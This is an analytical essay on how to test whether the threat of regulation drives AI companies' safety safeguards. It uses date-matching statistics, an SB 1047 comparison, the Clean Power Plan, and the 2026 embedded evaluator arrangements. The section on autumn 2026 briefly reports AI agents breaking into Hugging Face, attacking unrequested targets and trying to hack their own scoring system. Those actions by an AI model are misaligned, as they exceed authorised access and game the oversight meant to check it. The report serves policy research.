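The numbers in brackets count the ways to put exactly 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 of the safeguards in high-threat months. There are 4,096 ways (2 to the power of 12) to divide all 12 between high and low months. At least 10 would have to fall in high-threat months for the probability of getting that many or more by chance to be below 5%. For 10, it is about 2%.

Narrower windows make a better test. If the threat was high in only a third of the months, 8 or more matches would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But a researcher has to fix the windows before looking at the safeguards, because almost every month since 2023 has contained some bill, hearing or order that could easily be matched to a safeguard after the fact.

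The safeguards in the table are also far from independent. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, and several did so within days of each other, so these frameworks are closer to one decision than to several. Suppose 6 of the 12 safeguards come from a single summit, so that all six fall in a high-threat month or none do, while the other six are independent. The group has a 50% chance of falling in a high-threat month. If it does, only two of the other six have to do so to make a total of 8, which happens 89% of the time. If it doesn't, 8 is impossible. The chance of 8 or more matches is therefore about 45%, compared with 19% if all 12 were independent.

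The Paris frameworks also show why the decision date matters. The companies promised them in May 2024, on the day the California Senate passed SB 1047, which seems to suggest that regulation was a motive. The publication date seems to count against this, because the frameworks came out three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, when the federal threat had just fallen. Both dates are weak evidence, because they were set by summits organised months ahead.

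A better check on luck keeps clustered safeguards together, so that summit frameworks don't count as independent evidence. A researcher moves the whole list of safeguards forward by one month, then by two, and so on, sending any date that runs past the end back to the start, and counts the matches with the threat score each time. July 2023 to November 2026 is 41 months, so the list has 41 possible positions, including the real one. If only one other position gives at least as many matches as the real one, the chance of doing so well by luck is about 2 in 41, or 5%.

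### Which came first

A threat that causes safeguards should rise before companies decide on them. One way to test this is to estimate

safeguards decided this quarter = a + b × (threat last quarter) + c × (threat next quarter)

where a is the usual number of safeguards. If companies respond to the threat, b should be positive. The later threat can't have caused the safeguards, so c should be close to zero unless the safeguards changed the threat or the company saw it coming. A negative c would fit successful forestalling. A positive c could mean that legislators copied the safeguards into bills, as with shaping, or that the company expected the threat before the researcher's score registered it.

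The American laws on frontier AI mostly came after the safeguards they resemble. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, and SB 53 made publishing such frameworks compulsory in California in 2025. A study that compared safeguards only with laws from the same period could conclude that companies adopted the safeguards because they feared regulation, when in fact legislators had copied the companies.

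Timing also depends on how fast companies and legislatures can act. A company can announce a policy within weeks of an alarming test result, while a state bill usually has to wait for the next session. If the same result worries both, the safeguard will come first even though neither affected the other. If the company takes longer than the legislature, the bill will come first and look like the cause of the safeguard.

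The period from mid-2023 to the end of 2026 has only 14 quarters from which to estimate the equation's three numbers, and most of those quarters have at most one new safeguard. A researcher might learn more by writing down the expected order of events for a few bills and checking each order against dated documents.

### The Clean Power Plan

Comparing companies that are more exposed with those that are less exposed, as Ellison and Wolfram did for drug prices, deals with many of these problems. The economist Lily Hsueh made the same kind of comparison for climate rules, as she describes in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*.

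In June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Hsueh studied how much Fortune Global 500 companies disclosed about their emissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which scores each company out of 100, between 2011 and 2015. American and foreign companies had about the same average score until 2013, but in 2014 the American average rose more sharply. Court challenges and a change of administration kept the plan from ever taking effect, so companies were responding to a rule they only expected.

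Hsueh also compared companies with and without an executive in charge of climate change. After the EPA proposed the plan, American companies with such an executive were about twice as likely to disclose. Among companies that disclosed, the plan was associated with scores nearly 14 points higher at those with such an executive than at those without. She attributes this to disclosure being easier when someone already does the work. She first modeled whether a company would take part, then how much it would disclose, so that the unusual companies that chose to take part didn't distort the second result.

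The comparison is much stronger evidence than a match of dates, but it has weaknesses. The plan covered power plants, and most of the world's largest companies don't run any. Among energy, utilities and materials companies, the difference between those with and without a manager ranged from 8 to 18 points, so it was not clearly larger where the threat was most direct. American companies may also have responded to other national events, such as the November 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China.

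In those years companies generally answered the Carbon Disclosure Project's questionnaire by about the end of May, so many of the 2014 answers probably came before the June proposal. President Obama had ordered the EPA to write the rule a year earlier, in June 2013. If the threat caused the rise in 2014, companies may have been reacting to his order.

Hsueh's results support the claim that a proposed rule can increase disclosure. They don't support her stronger conclusion that credible and stable regulation is necessary for companies to act, because American and foreign companies were already disclosing before 2014.

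### An AI version, using SB 1047

SB 1047 is the best candidate for a similar study because it would have applied only to some developers. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, as well as expensive modified versions of those models. Few if any models on the market in mid-2024 were that large. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its biggest Llama 3.1 model, a bit over a third of the threshold. The next generation of models from Meta, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could be expected to exceed the threshold, while a smaller developer such as Cohere had much less reason to worry about the bill.

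A researcher could score developers in both groups, before Wiener introduced the bill and just before the veto, on two kinds of safeguard. One kind is what the bill would have required, such as a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down. The other is safeguards the bill did not cover, such as watermarks on AI images. With invented scores out of 10, the results might look like this:

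| | January 2024 | September 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be covered: safeguards in the bill | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Unlikely to be covered: safeguards in the bill | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Likely to be covered: other safeguards | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Unlikely to be covered: other safeguards | 4 | 5 | +1 |

On the safeguards in the bill, developers likely to be covered improved by three points and the rest by one. On other safeguards, both groups improved by one point. The estimated effect of the bill is therefore (3 − 1) − (1 − 1), or two points. If the larger developers had been improving everything faster, the gap would have appeared for both kinds of safeguard.

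The Seoul commitments would confound much of this comparison, because companies on both sides of the threshold signed them in May 2024, in the middle of the study, and they cover many of the same safeguards as the bill. Larger developers also have more capable models, which gives them more reason to test for dangerous abilities whatever the law requires. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework highest of the 12, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Anthropic was more exposed to frontier bills than Cohere, but it was also developing more dangerous technology.

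Amendments to the bill offer a better comparison. The first version also covered smaller models if they could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and legislators later replaced that test with the $100 million minimum. A few developers may therefore have fallen outside the bill without changing anything. If they slowed their work on safeguards while larger developers continued theirs, neither capabilities nor the Seoul summit could easily explain the difference. There may be only two or three such companies, though, so the result would be closer to a set of case studies than to Hsueh's statistics.

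Her finding about managers would also be worth testing. A developer with an established safety team can write a framework easily, while one without may do nothing even if it is more worried about the bill.

### When the threat falls

Most rival explanations for safeguards involve things that keep growing, such as model capabilities, the number of customers, and the number of incidents. None of these explains why a company would abandon a safeguard soon after a bill failed. The most demanding test is therefore whether companies drop safeguards when the threat falls, and especially whether those most exposed to the bill drop the most.

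Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate changes from backsliding when companies don't publish a list of changes with reasons. In its April 2025 revision, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. The timing is consistent with a fading threat of regulation, but the wording of the revision suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition.

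Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is similar. According to Anterola and colleagues, the previous version named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off deciding on a threshold, and the new version dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for the capability, but its policy no longer committed it to adding safeguards at any particular level.

A new law can itself lead companies to promise less. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework. Once those fines applied, every precise promise carried a legal risk, and a careful lawyer would have suggested vaguer wording. To find out why a framework became weaker, a researcher would look at the developer's practice as well as the text. If the developer removed a promise to run certain tests but still runs them, fear of fines is the more likely reason. If it also stopped the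 tests, it may have lost its reason for doing them.

Counting specific commitments regularly would show whether they disappear when the regulatory threat falls. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which found that 9 of 12 policies had conditions for halting deployment and 8 had conditions for halting development. This count could be repeated after each veto, repeal or election. A single decline wouldn't be enough to establish a link, since frameworks change for many reasons, but several declines after separate falls in the threat would be hard to attribute to other causes.

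### Other reasons for safeguards

New capabilities probably explain some of the clearest cases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 on the day the House of Representatives passed the moratorium on state AI laws, when the threat of regulation was falling. Unlike that threat, capability tests explain both the timing and the type of safeguard.

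Competitors can act faster than any legislature. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded evaluators on the same day. Developers can also follow competitors in adopting frameworks or retreating from them. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework states that its protections would reduce society's risk only if other developers provided similar ones. A company that believes this has a reason to wait for its rivals, regardless of what it expects from legislators.

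A company can face pressure from its staff at about the same time as pressure from a bill. Jan Leike, who led part of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. On 28 May OpenAI's board formed a safety committee. The California Senate had passed SB 1047 a week earlier, but Leike's criticism was about OpenAI's own conduct and explains the committee at least as well. Messages to employees, or evidence that the board had discussed the committee before he left, would help decide between the two explanations.

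Customer demand is a more plausible reason for some safeguards than for others. A bank buying access to a model will ask how the developer protects the bank's data, and may refuse to sign without an answer, but it has little reason to ask about biological weapons. If a developer introduces a safeguard together with a new product for businesses and describes the safeguard in sales contracts, customer demand is the obvious explanation.

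Summits are the hardest cause to separate from regulation, because governments organise them. A company might sign a commitment in Seoul to please a minister who could otherwise propose a law, or to avoid the embarrassment of refusing in front of its competitors. The commitment's deadline explains when the company published its framework, but not why it agreed to write one. Researchers should therefore look at what happened before the company signed, and treat the later publication as part of the same decision.

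For each safeguard, a researcher could list these causes, the evidence for each, and which of them came before the decision. When several apply, as they often will, the researcher needs to know whether the company would have adopted the safeguard without any prospect of a law, and matching dates can't show that.

### Autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the system that scored them. Over the following months, members of Congress worked on proposals to regulate frontier AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to embedded evaluators. The threat of regulation and the safeguards increased at the same time, but the break-in could have caused both.

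An invented example shows how a shared cause can mislead. Suppose 4 of 14 quarters had a serious incident, and each of those four also had a new bill and a new safeguard. Of the other ten quarters, five had a new bill and five didn't, and two in each group had a new safeguard. Overall, safeguards appeared in 6 of the 9 quarters with a bill (67%) and in 2 of the 5 without one (40%). In the quarters without an incident, the rate was 40% with or without a bill, so the apparent effect of bills came entirely from the quarters with incidents.

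Real data may not allow even that comparison, because so few quarters had an important bill under consideration without a major incident. The spring and summer of 2024, when SB 1047 was moving through the legislature, are more useful than autumn 2026 because no incident on this scale occurred in those months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and argued for slowing the improvement of AI models. The reasons he gave were not about law. The first was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and Ball identifies the Hugging Face incident as the second. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the essay on 12 September, so the decision came no later than that.

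The choice of safeguard also fits the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning is sound. A company that only wanted to impress legislators could have chosen something cheaper and less intrusive.

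Outside scrutiny was increasing before July, too. METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and in March 2026 it described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out the company's approach to outside assessments. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in previous evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Some deeper access that autumn was therefore likely even without the break-in, though the incident may have affected how much access the companies gave and how soon.

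Regulation could still have played a part. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures, with the industry policing itself.

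The accord may not have prevented any regulation, since Trump had already resisted calls for new safety rules. It looks like forestalling because the companies agreed to safeguards and the president declined to impose rules. But Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators 17 days before the accord, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", which suggests he was not hoping it would replace a law.

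The accord better explains what OpenAI did next. Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that when OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord, did not mention Altman's promise, and offered less than he had promised. The accord calls for an independent evaluator but not for employee-level access. OpenAI delivered something close to what the government had asked for, which suggests that the request mattered or that it was a convenient lower standard.

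Anthropic's later statements look more like attempts to shape regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. If Congress adopted those principles, Anthropic would need to change less than its competitors. But Amodei may also have published them because he thought they would make AI safer. The evaluators had also already started work by then.

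Internal records written between the break-in and 12 September would be the best evidence. If Anthropic's managers were already negotiating permanent access with METR in June, the incident did not begin the process. If they first discussed it after a call from a senator's office, the threat of law becomes a much more likely cause. Comparing companies could also help. Mascellino names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as signatories that had disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems. If companies adopted evaluators because of their own incidents, these three should have gone further than companies that had none to disclose but faced the same bills.

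### Adoption and substance

A company under pressure may adopt a safeguard and then do very little to carry it out. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined this problem at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised the EPA that they would look for their own violations and report them, in return for lighter penalties. Short and Toffel checked whether these facilities' compliance improved after they made the promise.

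Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had a poor record or had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. One interpretation is that companies that volunteer without a threat are usually willing to do the work, while those that sign because they have to will do as little as possible.

For AI, this means that the number of safeguards could rise with the threat while their quality falls. Suppose that without a threat, four of ten companies adopt a safeguard and three of them carry it out. Under a strong threat, eight adopt it, but still only three carry it out. However, the threats Short and Toffel studied came from existing law and an agency with inspectors, so the threat of a possible future law may have a different effect. AI developers also had no equivalent of the regular inspections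 that made follow-through more likely.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides the best evidence on whether AI companies follow through on their commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Two people independently scored each of 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.

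The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, did worst, at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The earlier group had a little more time, but it also included most of the leading developers, which already did more of what the commitments required.

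Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eleven companies had no public evidence of meeting any of the three indicators. The study's summary gives the average as 17% and its main text gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit only the lower figure. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, is misleading because companies whose models don't generate either passed automatically. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was 84%.

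A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting, and some have good reason to keep security measures secret. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Its cut-off date is convenient because the evidence ends three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. Scoring the same 30 indicators again for the end of 2025 would show whether follow-through declined after the federal threat weakened, and whether it declined less at companies with more to fear from California.

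The embedded evaluators of 2026 differ a lot in substance, although a simple list would record each as the same safeguard:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the details of Apollo's work, including its team size of six, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the details of METR's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as the two assessors besides Apollo. AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;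 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The public may learn little even when evaluators have broad access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which depended on redacted material. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw.

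Researchers could measure these terms as well as adoption. They could score each arrangement on access, length, freedom to publish and whether the company can end it at will, then score it again when the first contracts expire. Transluce's six-week pilot and Apollo's four-month pilot will both be over by spring 2027, when many state legislatures will be in session. If OpenAI extends the pilots in full only while a relevant bill is advancing, that would be better evidence of its motives than the date it announced them.
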